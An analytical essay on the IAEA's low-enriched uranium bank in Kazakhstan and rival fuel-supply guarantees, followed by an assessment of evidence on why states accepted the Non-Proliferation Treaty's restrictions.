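In 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, called for a new approach to enrichment and reprocessing that would assure states of fuel while limiting the number of new plants. About a dozen proposals followed over the next four years, according to Rauf (2015), who coordinated the agency's work on fuel assurances. In one of them, in September 2006, Sam Nunn, a former US senator and co-chairman of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), offered the agency $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett towards a reserve that the IAEA would own. Member states had to add $100 million and the agency had to approve the reserve within two years, a deadline Buffett extended three times. A former NTI official recalls in NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank* that Buffett wanted governments to show tangible support.

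The United States pledged $49.5 million, the European Union up to €25 million, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Kuwait's pledge, in March 2009, took the total past the target.

The agency's Board of Governors usually decides by consensus, but it voted on the bank on 3 December 2010. Of its 35 members, 28 voted in favour and none voted against. Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia and Venezuela abstained, and Pakistan was absent. A year earlier, eight members had voted against a similar reserve that Russia offered to keep at Angarsk in Siberia.

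The country-by-country votes collected by Horner in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* suggest that opinion shifted less than it first appears. None of the eight opponents voted yes the second time. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained, Pakistan did not take part, and Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the Board. India and Kenya went from abstaining to voting in favour, and India said it would like to take part in such schemes as a supplier.

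Kazakhstan was the only country that offered to host the bank. It mines more uranium than any other country, and its Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen already had the necessary licences and equipment. The talks still took almost three and a half years, which Rauf blames on inexperience on both sides and on the IAEA's demands. The parties signed the host agreement on 27 August 2015. Under its terms, the IAEA owns the uranium and pays one euro a year for storage, and Kazakhstan may not seize the material or restrict its export (Republic of Kazakhstan, *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic*, 2016). The agreement entered into force on 31 January 2017 for ten years, and renews automatically unless either side gives a year's notice.

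The first 32 cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, arrived on 17 October 2019. Another 28 arrived on 10 December, completing the stock of 90 tonnes. The Astana Times' *IAEA LEU Bank completes second shipment of low enriched uranium* reports that the second delivery was Kazakh uranium enriched in Russia. According to NucNet, a nuclear news agency, the donors' $150 million should cover the bank's costs for 20 years.

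### Who can buy, and on what terms

A government can apply when exceptional circumstances have interrupted the supply of LEU to a power plant and it cannot get any from the market, from another state or in any other way. The IAEA then applies three tests:

- The state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, which will cover the fuel it receives.
- The agency's latest safeguards report found no diversion of declared nuclear material there.
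- The Board is not considering any issue about safeguards in that state.

The Board approved these criteria in advance, so it doesn't vote on individual requests. The director general decides and keeps the Board informed. This spares the applicant a round of bargaining among 35 governments, but leaves the director general to judge which circumstances are exceptional. In the IAEA's *Remarks at Signing of the Host State Agreement*, Yukiya Amano, then director general, spoke of an "unforeseen, non-commercial disruption". Power Technology, a trade publication, reports that the agency would not elaborate.

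Most NPT parties can meet the two inspection conditions. The agency's finding needs to cover only declared material, so a buyer does not need an Additional Protocol. India, Israel and Pakistan do not qualify because they have not opened all their nuclear work to inspectors.

The condition about issues before the Board is the most likely to cause a dispute. Harvey's *From Theory to Reality* defends it as fairly objective, since a majority of the Board could reject a spurious accusation. But a state fails the condition as soon as the Board takes up an issue about it, before anyone has found it in breach. A government that expects accusations therefore has the same reason to distrust the bank as it had to distrust the six suppliers' 2006 offer. Iran was already in this position when the Board approved the bank. Its envoy called the bank "a new problem", and *IAEA board approves nuclear fuel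 bank*, a news agency report published by Fox News, interpreted this as a reference to Iran's own exclusion.

Before the fuel leaves Kazakhstan, the buyer pays the full cost of replacing it, and the agency uses the money to restock the bank with LEU. This stops the bank from undercutting commercial suppliers and spares other members the expense. But it means the bank insures a buyer only against suppliers' refusal to sell. In a general shortage, the buyer would still pay the resulting high price.

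The buyer also accepts lasting conditions on the fuel. It may use the LEU only for power reactors, and needs the agency's consent to enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on. Rauf considers the full set of conditions stricter than the NSG's guidelines or any national export controls.

### Whether buyers must give up enrichment

Under the plan the IAEA Board approved in 2010, which Horner quotes, a state can be eligible for the bank's fuel and still build or expand its own fuel-cycle plants. The secretariat had told members the same thing that January. None of the published criteria mentions the buyer's own plants, so Brazil, which enriches uranium and accepts full-scope safeguards, could apply. The IAEA's documents contradict Dalton (2015), who reported in *IAEA Governors Asked To Approve Kazakhstan LEU Bank Agreement* that buyers would have to "refrain from operating uranium enrichment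 or spent-fuel reprocessing facilities".

Dalton may have misread the rule that a buyer cannot enrich or reprocess the bank's own uranium without consent. That rule covers only the material a state buys from the bank, not its other nuclear work. He may also have been thinking of earlier proposals, some of which did require renunciation. The UAE's ambassador in Vienna, Hamad Alkaabi, told NTI that those proposals may have left some "mistrust" around the 2006 plan.

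### The Russian, British and American guarantees

Three other guarantees took effect at about the same time. They differ mainly in how far the buyer still depends on a supplier government.

| Scheme | Who holds the fuel | Who decides on release | Who could still block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA LEU Bank | The IAEA, in Kazakhstan | The IAEA's director general | Kazakhstan or a transit state, by breaking its agreement |
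| Angarsk reserve | Russia, until the port of St Petersburg | The IAEA's director general | Russia, by breaking its agreement |
| British guarantee | Nobody: it protects deliveries under an existing contract | The supplier's government, once the director general confirms eligibility | The supplier's government, in some cases lawfully |
| American Assured Fuel Supply | The United States | The United States | The United States |

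Russia pays for the reserve at Angarsk, 120 tonnes of LEU that the IAEA valued at roughly $250 million. The eligibility tests are essentially the same as those for the agency's own bank. Under the plan described in Horner's earlier report, *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*, the buyer would pay in advance and Russia would ship the LEU to St Petersburg, where ownership would pass to the IAEA and immediately on to the buyer. Russia has guaranteed the export licences, according to Yudin's *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011).

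Russia formally has no say in who gets the fuel, but it owns the fuel until it reaches the port, so a buyer that had quarrelled with Moscow would have to trust Moscow to deliver. In 2011 a Ukrainian company held a tenth of the shares in the enrichment centre on the same site. Russia and Ukraine are now at war, so those shares, like Iran's stake in Eurodif, are probably worth little.

The model agreement for the British guarantee, in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011), commits a supplier government, "so far as it is able", not to interrupt deliveries under an enrichment contract. The guarantee involves no stock of fuel. The buyer must belong to the NPT and pass the same safeguards tests. Britain originally wanted to require an Additional Protocol too, but the Board approved a version without that condition in March 2011.

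The supplier may still suspend the export licence if its international obligations or "published export licensing standards" require it to. The model agreement doesn't freeze those standards at signing, so a new law like the one that stopped American fuel for Tarapur could apparently still end deliveries. An agreement also lasts at most three years, and the parties can only negotiate over a breach unless they agree on another procedure. Harvey concedes that no court could punish a supplier that broke its promise. He thinks the guarantee would still help, because a supplier that refused a buyer the IAEA had certified would appear to be acting for purely political reasons.

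The American Assured Fuel Supply came into force in August 2011. The United States made its stock by diluting highly enriched uranium, which yields many times its weight in LEU. The American Nuclear Society commentary *Will the nuclear fuel bank open for business?* gives the amount diluted as 17.4 tonnes. Because the United States operates the reserve, a buyer would need American officials both to release the fuel and to license its export. The reserve could therefore help a customer cut off by another supplier, but not one that has fallen out with the United States.

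The IAEA's bank is better protected from suppliers, though perhaps not completely. Rauf reports that some supplier states wanted the agency to ask for their consent before reselling uranium they had provided. The secretariat objected that this would make the guarantee worthless. The model supply agreement nevertheless subjects the fuel to conditions the IAEA needs in order to meet its obligations to the states where the uranium originated or was processed. In a 2012 internal note, the secretariat took this to mean that the director general alone would decide who was eligible. A supplier could dispute that reading, and a buyer would not want such a dispute during a fuel crisis.

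### What 90 tonnes would cover

The IAEA says its stock could fuel a typical reactor for three years, enough to power a large city. The official who accepted the last delivery described the stock as about one full core for a 1,000-megawatt reactor. The two estimates are consistent because operators usually replace about a third of the core at each refuelling, so a full core equals about three reloads.

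Suppose a newcomer has a single 1,000-megawatt reactor that it refuels once a year, and its supplier cuts it off just after a refuelling. The reactor can run for a year on the fuel it already has. The bank's three reloads would then keep it going for three more years, probably long enough to find a new supplier or outlast many political disputes. The newcomer would be much worse off if the cut-off came before the reactor had started, because the first core would use the bank's whole stock and leave nothing for the first reload.

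A country with four such reactors needs four reloads a year, and the bank has three. If the country spread them over all four reactors, they would last about nine months. The country would soon have to shut reactors down or run them at reduced power.

A large reactor uses about 20 tonnes of fuel a year, so 90 tonnes of uranium would last one reactor roughly four and a half years, or four reactors a little over one year. However, the agency describes the stock as 90 tonnes of uranium *hexafluoride*, and fluorine makes up about a third of that compound's weight. If the 90 tonnes includes the fluorine, only about 61 tonnes is uranium, enough for one reactor for about three years.

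Either way, the bank is tiny compared with the market, which according to Rauf supplies more than 380 reloads a year. It could help one small buyer in a political dispute. If a war or trade embargo cut off several buyers at once, the first to apply could empty it, and the agency would have to find replacement LEU in the same disrupted market.

The bank also supplies only LEU. Before a reactor can use it, a factory has to convert it into solid fuel and build that into assemblies for the particular reactor design. Trend, an Azerbaijani news outlet, notes that few countries can do this and that buyers have no guarantee one of them would agree. A government that can persuade enrichment companies to stop deliveries can probably persuade fuel factories to do the same.

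Some early critics and supporters wanted the bank to include a fabrication service. NTI replies that reactors use many types of fuel, so stocking finished assemblies would be far more expensive, while most reactors can use fuel made from the same LEU. Rauf added that fabrication carries no proliferation risk comparable to enrichment and that it was not possible to take more than "one bite at a time". These are good reasons for stocking LEU, but they don't help a buyer that cannot find a factory to make its fuel. The British proposal leaves open a later guarantee for fabrication, which would address that gap more directly.

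Transport is another weak point. The buyer takes over the LEU at the Ulba plant and becomes responsible for moving it and for any accident on the way. Kazakhstan is landlocked, and the railway to St Petersburg runs for several thousand kilometres through Russia. Russia promised in June 2015 not to interfere with the agency's shipments, and China later signed a transit agreement. A buyer in conflict with one of them could ask to use the other route, but a buyer that both governments wanted to isolate would have to rely on them to keep their word.

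### Developing states' objections

The governments that didn't support the Angarsk reserve in 2009 feared it could "erode their Article 4 rights", a diplomat told Horner. At the 2010 NPT Review Conference, the Non-Aligned Movement rejected attempts to use the "alleged 'sensitivity'" of peaceful nuclear activities as a reason to discourage them. According to Yudin, some non-supplier states also suspected a supplier "cartel" of wanting to corner the market, and thought such schemes would add another form of discrimination to the one between nuclear-weapon states and the rest.

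To address the fear for states' rights, the IAEA wrote into the bank's terms that members could still build their own plants. The secretariat defended the word "sensitive" by pointing out that the Board had long ago applied it to enrichment and reprocessing when setting the rules for technical assistance. The cartel charge is weak against the bank, since the agency owns the fuel and nobody has to buy it. It is harder to dismiss for the British guarantee, because supplier governments keep control of the licences.

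Supporters backed the bank for different reasons. An American official told Horner that non-proliferation was "paramount" for the United States, while some other supporters saw the bank as an "insurance policy". A government can discourage enrichment by making fuel imports more secure, without taking away anyone's right to enrich. But the developing states also worried about what suppliers would do next, since suppliers can more easily argue that nobody needs enrichment technology if every country has access to a fuel bank. The NSG adopted its stricter criteria for exporting that technology in 2011, a few months after the Board's vote. There is no evidence that the bank led to those criteria, but a government that had abstained could have felt its caution was justified.

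Neither the Angarsk plan nor the reserve put to a vote in 2010 had a renunciation condition, so the absence of one doesn't by itself explain why the 2010 vote was softer. In 2009, according to NTI, Russia told the other NPT parties that there would be no requirement, "explicit or implicit", to give up any rights, but eight Board members still voted no. By 2010, the United States had lobbied hard, governments had had more time to study the plan, and three opponents had left the Board. The new reserve would also belong to the agency. Dropping renunciation may have been necessary to get broad support, but it wasn't enough to win over the states most suspicious of suppliers.

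### Why nobody has used the bank

As far as the public record shows, no state has drawn on the IAEA's bank. The Diplomatic Insight's *IAEA establishes low enriched uranium bank in Kazakhstan*, which reproduces an agency post from December 2022, describes it as fully stocked. That doesn't prove that nobody has used it, because a buyer pays to refill it. But the director general would have had to inform the Board of any request, and news of the first one would probably have got out. There are no public reports of releases to foreign buyers from the Russian or American reserves either, though governments may have publicised those less.

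The bank's supporters say it can succeed without selling anything, if a country decides against enrichment because it trusts the bank and the market then meets all its fuel needs. Laura Holgate, one of the planners, told NTI, "No one loses if the LEU is not used." Deposit insurance works similarly, since savers who trust it have no reason to rush to withdraw their money.

Others doubt that the bank meets a real need. When the Board approved it, John Ritch, then head of the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, said that nobody had explained how it would come to be used. In World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank*, he questioned why other governments would deny fuel to a country that kept its commitments, and why that country would then turn to those same governments for help. His objection has been weaker since 2019, because the agency now owns the uranium and does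 not need those governments to supply it, but it still applies to fabrication and transport.

An example of a state dropping or postponing an enrichment plan because of the bank would help tell these explanations apart, but NTI's own history of the project doesn't give one. The UAE helped pay for the bank and buys its fuel abroad, but it had ruled out enrichment before the Board approved the plan. Iran and Saudi Arabia have both pursued enrichment since the bank opened. This evidence favours the sceptics, but it is incomplete because governments that never start a programme rarely announce why.

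Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also supports the sceptics. It gave several European countries with Soviet-designed reactors an urgent reason to stop depending on Russian fuel. Their main difficulty was finding another company that could make fuel assemblies for those reactors, and a stock of LEU could not solve that.

The bank costs $150 million over 20 years, or $7.5 million a year, so even a small benefit might justify it. It also has no renunciation condition, so if a state with one or two reactors says it fears a cut-off, other governments can reasonably ask why the bank is not enough. A state could answer that it fears losing its fabricator, or that a safeguards dispute would make it ineligible. A country planning four reactors could fairly reply that nine months of fuel is too little to rely on.

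## Whether promised access is why states accepted the restrictions

All but a handful of states belong to the NPT, and diplomats often cite this as proof that exchanging access for restraint worked. But a government could have joined for other reasons. Its rivals may have been joining too, a superpower may have insisted, it may have believed the promise of disarmament, or it may never have wanted a bomb. These explanations lead to different expectations:

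| Explanation | Who should join first | What should make members leave | Who should seek weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised access | States that want reactors and fuel | Suppliers withholding civil technology | States that receive little help |
| Neighbours' restraint | States whose rivals also join | A rival building a bomb | States with an armed rival |
| Superpower pressure | Allies and clients | A protector losing interest | States that no superpower can pressure |
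| Disarmament promise | Campaigners for disarmament | A new arms race | States that tire of waiting |
| Lack of interest | States with no serious enemy | Very little, since membership costs them little | Almost nobody |

Several of these can be true at once, and a country may have joined for one reason and stayed for another.

### Who joined, and when

Countries outside the treaty could still buy reactors for its first two decades, until the suppliers tightened their rules in 1992. Brazil made its 1975 agreement with West Germany while outside the treaty, and Argentina, Spain and South Africa all bought power reactors before they joined. Signing would have given these countries little that they couldn't already buy.

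Civil nuclear industry mattered more to West Germany, Italy and Japan. All three had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty by early 1970 but did not ratify it until 1975 or 1976. They spent much of the interval negotiating how inspectors would treat their plants, because they worried that intrusive inspection would put their companies at a disadvantage. This partly supports the claim that states accepted the restrictions because they were promised access, since these governments would not accept restrictions that damaged their civil programmes. But they already had much of the technology and mainly wanted to protect it.

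The political scientist Daniel Verdier has a theory of why different states needed different terms. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats the treaty as a contract that the nuclear powers offer to pairs of rival states. Call the value of what a state gives up by renouncing nuclear weapons *z*, which is larger the more intense its rivalry. Building the weapons would cost it *c*, and staying outside the treaty would bring a penalty *d*. It joins if the reward on offer, *a*, is large enough:

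*a* ≥ *z* − *c* − *d*

If *z* is 10, *c* is 4 and *d* is 2, the reward *a* must be worth at least 4. A state that joins must also prefer complying to cheating. If *q* is the chance that cheating goes undetected and *s* is the penalty for being caught, the condition is *a* + *s* ≥ (*z* − *c*) / (1 − *q*). When inspectors miss half of all cheating, the reward and the penalty together must be twice as large as under perfect inspection. A promise of access is therefore worth much less to the nuclear powers if inspection is poor.

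A treaty offers every state the same terms. This reduces negotiation, but it gives some states more than they needed to sign, and terms generous enough for the most reluctant state would mean very large concessions to all of them. Verdier shows that the nuclear powers do best by setting general terms that satisfy the easy cases, adding separate deals or threats for the harder ones, and leaving out the few that demand too much. He puts Mexico, Peru and Morocco among the easy cases because they were at peace with their neighbours and signing gave them American fuel for research reactors. South Korea and Taiwan needed separate treatment, while India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out.

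Verdier also counts Sweden among the countries that accepted the treaty because of its own terms. In 1963 its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but that its decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. Sweden is therefore a better example of the influence of neighbours' restraint than of access. Kaplow (2014) describes such exchanges, in which states give something up because others do too, as central to many agreements. Saudi Arabia's crown prince applied the same reasoning when he said his country would match an Iranian bomb.

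To test his theory, Verdier followed up to 157 countries and estimated how various characteristics changed the rate at which those still outside the treaty ratified it. In his preferred model:

- A long-running military rivalry with another state lowered the rate by 41%.
- A formal defence guarantee from a superpower raised it by 71%.
- Income per person one standard deviation above the mean lowered it by 35%, and a population one standard deviation above the mean lowered it by 23%.
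- American aid one standard deviation above the mean raised it by only 4%.

The first two results fit the explanations based on security and superpower influence. A neighbour's ratification also seemed to speed up a country's own, but that result was only weakly significant. The findings on wealth and size fit the access claim poorly, because rich and populous countries have the most use for power reactors and should have signed quickly. Verdier's explanation is that these countries could also most easily afford a bomb.

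Members of the Rio Pact, the defence treaty between the United States and Latin America, don't fit the pattern. They ratified 57% more slowly than others, and Verdier says he has no ready explanation. This may be partly because Latin America had had its own treaty banning nuclear weapons since 1967, so governments there had less need for another.

The study does not measure access, which is its main weakness for judging the access claim. It has no variable for civil nuclear help or for plans to build reactors. The reward Verdier cites from the treaty's text is the cheap use of peaceful nuclear explosions under Article V, which nobody ever requested. Ratification is also an imperfect measure of acceptance. Solingen (1995), in *The New Multilateralism and Nonproliferation*, distinguishes formal from effective commitment, remarking that "Iraq is no Costa Rica". Both countries had ratified the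 treaty, and Iraq then ran a secret weapons programme.

Verdier's most useful finding for the access claim is that countries ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty at about half the rate between 1977 and 1991 as in the years before and after. He argues that suppliers were divided in that period, so countries outside the treaty could buy more easily and had less reason to sign. Membership became more valuable when the suppliers agreed in 1992 to require full-scope safeguards, and Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Algeria all joined during the 1990s. If he is right, the threat of losing access persuaded governments that had not joined when they were promised it.

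But the Cold War ended in the same years, South Africa dismantled apartheid, and Argentina and Brazil had by then replaced their military governments and opened their nuclear plants to each other. Verdier removed his variable for the post-Cold War period before testing this explanation because it coincided with the suppliers' recovery, so his model can't separate the effects of the two.

### The role of superpower pressure

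Verdier assumes that the nuclear powers act together. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, ask why the United States and the Soviet Union would have done so when they agreed on so little else. They argue that both superpowers had learned early on how badly the spread of weapons could disrupt their alliances, so the two colluded to force some states to comply. Neither could have done this alone if the other had protected those states.

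In this theory, pressure and the bargain depend on each other. The superpowers could not practically coerce a hundred governments, so most had to comply voluntarily, and the treaty's exchange gave them a reason to. The theory's predictions match data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. This makes the treaty's promises important even though they did not persuade the most resistant states. The data don't show which promise mattered to the states that complied voluntarily, and many of those would probably have gone without a bomb anyway.

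### How few states tried to build a bomb

The typical member accepted the restrictions in large part because it had little interest in nuclear weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) uses data on each country in each year from 1954 to 2000. Its percentages imply about fifteen new weapons programmes in roughly 6,200 country-years, or about one per 400. Twenty-eight countries began or inherited power reactors between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued a weapon, though four of them seriously considered it.

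These low numbers don't show which governments didn't want a bomb and which ones the treaty or a superpower discouraged. Governments' own statements are not much more reliable. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) quotes Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984, who said that building a bomb there would be "stupid" because the country faced no threats. But Miller's data list Brazil among the states that pursued nuclear weapons. Either the coding is wrong, or the minister did not speak for everyone in his government.

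### Whether civil help restrains or arms its recipients

Two studies that Miller summarises are evidence against the idea that receiving civil nuclear help makes states less likely to seek weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) counted civil nuclear cooperation agreements between governments and found that states with more of them were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Brown and Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) found a similar pattern for IAEA technical aid on the nuclear fuel cycle.

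The usual explanation for the correlation is that civil help trains engineers and supplies equipment, which makes a weapon cheaper and more tempting. The correlation could also come, at least partly, from the recipients' intentions. A government that already wants a bomb has an obvious reason to seek civil agreements, and a country surrounded by enemies might want both a weapon and a powerful friend that sells reactors. Brown and Kaplow's result also concerns fuel-cycle aid, so it isn't evidence that helping a country build a cancer clinic is linked to weapons programs.

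Miller measured whether a country had a power reactor running or under construction, which is narrower than Fuhrmann's measure. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a reactor. Countries with a reactor running or under construction had a 0.51% chance a year of starting a weapons programme, against 0.20% for the rest. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.10), since it rests on about four programmes. If only running reactors are counted, the difference reverses, with 0.17% a year for countries that had one and 0.25% for the rest.

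Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial. After Miller adjusted for this, the odds of starting a weapons programme were 1.4 times as high in countries with a reactor running or under construction. The corresponding figure for industrial capacity was 7.2. He ran nine models with different definitions and controls. Reactors were associated with lower odds in seven of them, but their effect was not statistically significant in any of the nine.

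With so few cases, such models can reliably detect only a large effect. The results also depend on how single countries are coded. Iran counts as having had an energy programme before it sought weapons, although work on its reactor had stopped during the war with Iraq. Leaving Iran out weakens the one result that came close to showing that reactors encourage weapons. Miller's study is decent evidence against a strong link between reactors and weapons, but it doesn't show that reactors make a country peaceful.

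Verdier cites two earlier studies that found treaty members less likely to develop nuclear weapons. The treaty may not be the cause, because governments that don't want a bomb are more willing to promise not to build one. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to correct for this by estimating how inclined each government was to make such commitments, and still found that members were less likely to seek weapons. This suggests that the treaty itself has some effect. But that effect may not come from promised access, because members also accept inspections and see their neighbours accept them.

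### How the same help can do both

Verdier's first inequality helps explain how assistance can win consent and spread weapons capability at the same time. He treats *c*, the cost of building a weapon, as fixed, but civil assistance can lower it. In the earlier example, the reward had to be worth 4. If training and equipment cut the cost of a weapon from 4 to 3, the reward must be worth 5. Assistance restrains the recipient only if it raises the value of staying in the treaty by more than it lowers the cost of a weapon.

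The balance depends on the kind of help. A power reactor that runs on imported fuel gives its owner some useful skills and a great deal to lose, because the supplier can cut off the fuel. An enrichment plant brings its owner much closer to a bomb and makes it less dependent on suppliers. Training is hard to classify because the supplier can't take it back. A supplier that wanted to trade access for restraint would sell reactors and fuel freely and withhold enrichment technology, which is roughly what the Nuclear Suppliers Group asks of its members in its guidelines.

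Miller finds that this dependence influenced several countries. Taiwan and South Korea had started weapons programmes before they began building power reactors with foreign help in the 1970s. Most of the Taiwanese officials at a 1977 meeting argued for accepting American demands, because nuclear plants would soon generate half of the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced similar American threats, and Canada said it would withhold power reactors unless Seoul gave up a planned reprocessing plant. Both governments ended their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

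Sweden had meant to make plutonium for weapons as a by-product of its civil reactors. By the early 1960s its planners had concluded that light-water reactors running on American enriched uranium made more financial sense. The fuel came with American inspection, and Sweden became steadily more dependent on a supplier that opposed a Swedish bomb. In Japan, the nuclear industry became a source of restraint. After North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, industry officials opposed even considering nuclear weapons, because doing so could endanger plans to reprocess spent fuel.

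All four countries were friendly with the United States, and Miller concedes that this makes them easy cases for his argument. Washington also threatened to withdraw military protection from Taiwan and South Korea, which may have worried them more than the loss of fuel. Other governments built weapons even though suppliers could have retaliated against their civil programmes. The United States never threatened France with sanctions, and it waived those on India and Pakistan when it had other priorities. South African leaders believed that they would remain under sanctions because of apartheid even if they gave up the bomb. Dependence restrains a government only if the supplier is willing both to cut off supply and to resume it afterwards.

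Reactors also attract attention. Miller compared 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were seeking weapons. The assessments underestimated the weapons programme 15% of the time if the country had a power reactor running or under construction, and 52% of the time if it had none. Declassified assessments are not a random sample, but the difference is large. The assessments also overestimated the programme far more often when there was a reactor, so analysts were more suspicious rather than more accurate. Countries seeking weapons faced American sanctions in 29% of the years in which they had a reactor running or under construction, and in 9% of the other years.

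### Whether suppliers simply made weapons harder to get

Gheorghe puts more weight on what suppliers refuse to sell. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), she argues that buyers who want weapons can play competing sellers off against each other, and that weapons spread more slowly when the great powers organise the sellers into a cartel. This is easiest when one great power dominates, harder when there are two, and hardest when there are several, especially if they are bitter rivals.

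Gheorghe traced the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, when sellers competed freely. Two did so between 1975 and 1990, after the Nuclear Suppliers Group formed. Between 1991 and 2014, North Korea acquired nuclear weapons and South Africa gave them up. If the group caused this slowdown, some states that appear to have accepted the treaty may just have been unable to buy what they needed.

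Five of the first seven countries are the nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises, and the slowdown looks less impressive without them. The count is then two for the early period (Israel and India) and two for the shorter period that followed (South Africa and Pakistan). Gheorghe could defend including the five because foreign suppliers contributed to several of their programmes. But the NPT entered into force only five years before her second period begins, so her counts cannot separate the treaty's effect from the cartel's.

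Verdier and Gheorghe also disagree about the facts. Gheorghe calls the group of the late 1970s and 1980s highly effective, while Verdier says its members stopped cooperating in 1977 and did not meet for thirteen years. The two accounts are partly compatible, because sales of whole enrichment and reprocessing plants fell while the control lists went out of date, and Iraq exploited the gap in those lists.

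### What the IAEA delivered

The IAEA's yearly spending on technical assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, according to Goodman. He calculates that $104 million would have kept pace with growth in prices, population and the agency's membership, so spending in 2024 was about 50% higher than those factors explain. Growth beyond those factors averaged less than 1% a year over the 56 years. Spending also outpaced the world economy by about half.

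The money pays for work such as treating cancer and using radiation to control insect pests. Divided among 150 countries, a round number chosen for illustration, it comes to about $1 million each, while a large power reactor costs billions. A government whose hospitals get their first radiotherapy machine may value the help far above its price, but it is hard to believe that a government seriously interested in nuclear weapons would give them up for that amount.

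Goodman says that the treaty helped to drive the growth, because donors gave extra money to projects in NPT countries as a visible benefit of membership. In 2010, for example, the United States and Japan helped launch a fund called the Peaceful Uses Initiative. But any member of the IAEA can apply for assistance, including states outside the treaty, so only the extra money is a benefit of joining. He adds that most nuclear cooperation happens through agreements between governments and contracts between companies. Nuclear power has spread from six countries in 1968 to more than thirty. The treaty may have made suppliers more willing to sell to those countries, but the countries paid for most of what they received.

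### What states asked for in 1995

Governments already in the treaty had one major chance to renegotiate. Article X required them to meet 25 years after the treaty took effect and decide, by majority vote, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The nuclear-weapon states badly wanted an indefinite extension. Indonesia and several other non-aligned states preferred a series of fixed periods, which would have let them threaten not to renew if the nuclear-weapon states broke their promises.

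The parties met in New York in April and May 1995. The United States and its allies had lobbied capitals for months, and more than a hundred states sponsored a resolution for indefinite extension. With a majority assured, the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, assembled a package that the parties adopted without a vote. It included indefinite extension, stronger review conferences, a set of "principles and objectives" based on a South African proposal, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Arab states had insisted on that resolution because Israel was outside the treaty.

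On disarmament, the principles called for a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, early negotiations to end the production of fissile material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals. On access, they called for preferential treatment of non-nuclear-weapon parties in peaceful cooperation, more transparent export controls, and adequate resources for the IAEA's technical assistance. The principles set a date for the test ban but did not specify an amount of aid or limit what suppliers could refuse.

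When the excluded states had leverage, they got more specific commitments on disarmament than on access. This counts against the idea that they cared most about access. The evidence isn't decisive, since governments tend to press for what they think is missing, and some may have been content with the civil nuclear help they already had. Arms control diplomats also ran many of the delegations, and energy ministries might have asked for something else.

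The access terms nevertheless had a clear purpose. Preferential treatment and the suppliers' full-scope safeguards rule, which the same document endorsed, together made membership more valuable. Members accepted a supplier restriction that served their interests, and the 2008 exemption for India took away part of what they had gained.

### Whether the disarmament promise kept members in

The nuclear-weapon states have a mixed record on the promises of 1995. They agreed on a test ban treaty in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force. Washington and Moscow have dismantled most of the warheads they had in the mid-1980s, so Verdier is too harsh in writing that the United States and the Soviet Union never delivered on disarmament. But disarmament has stopped. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian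 strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and that every nuclear-armed state is modernising its forces.

So far, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, in 2003, and it did so to build weapons. No member has left over slow progress on disarmament or over the suppliers' additional conditions on access, which suggests that neither disarmament nor access is the main reason members stay. Governments evidently get something else from membership, such as confidence that their neighbours are under inspection, or they fear the consequences of leaving.

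BASIC argues that broken promises damage the treaty's legitimacy without changing its legal force. States could therefore respond in ways such as refusing new inspection duties, as Brazil has done with the Additional Protocol, partly on these grounds.

The nuclear powers would also find it hard to disarm. Many allies joined the treaty because a superpower promised to defend them, if necessary with nuclear weapons. According to Verdier, serious disarmament would make those guarantees less credible and could lead the allies to reconsider forgoing nuclear weapons themselves. He thinks this is why the nuclear powers would not disarm, which was India's condition for signing.

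### Coerced, self-interested and principled acceptance

The evidence that states were coerced into accepting the restrictions is strongest for a few countries that had both a motive and some ability to build nuclear weapons. Taiwan and South Korea gave way when the United States threatened to cut off their nuclear fuel, reactors and security support. Access mattered a great deal in these cases because the supplier could take it away. A government that complies for this reason has not accepted the rule as legitimate, and it may stop complying once the threat ends.

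A much larger group of states accepted the restrictions out of self-interest. Verdier's easy cases gave up an option they hardly valued and got some civil help in return. Sweden wanted West Germany to stay non-nuclear, and Japan's nuclear companies wanted to protect their trade. Access was one of several benefits for these states, and it seems to have given them more reason to keep accepting the restrictions than to accept them in the first place. Once a country has reactors and an industry that depends on foreign fuel, people in its government have a reason to oppose building a weapon.

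Principled acceptance is the hardest to find in this evidence, partly because the statistical studies were not designed to detect it. If governments joined because they saw others doing so and came to regard membership as normal, ratifications should have sped up as the total grew. Verdier found no such effect. But a government can think a rule rightful without copying other governments, so this test would not detect every case of principled acceptance. Critics such as Thakur, Boulden and Weiss (2008) describe the treaty as a system of "nuclear apartheid", but that is their own judgement and is not evidence of what member governments believe.

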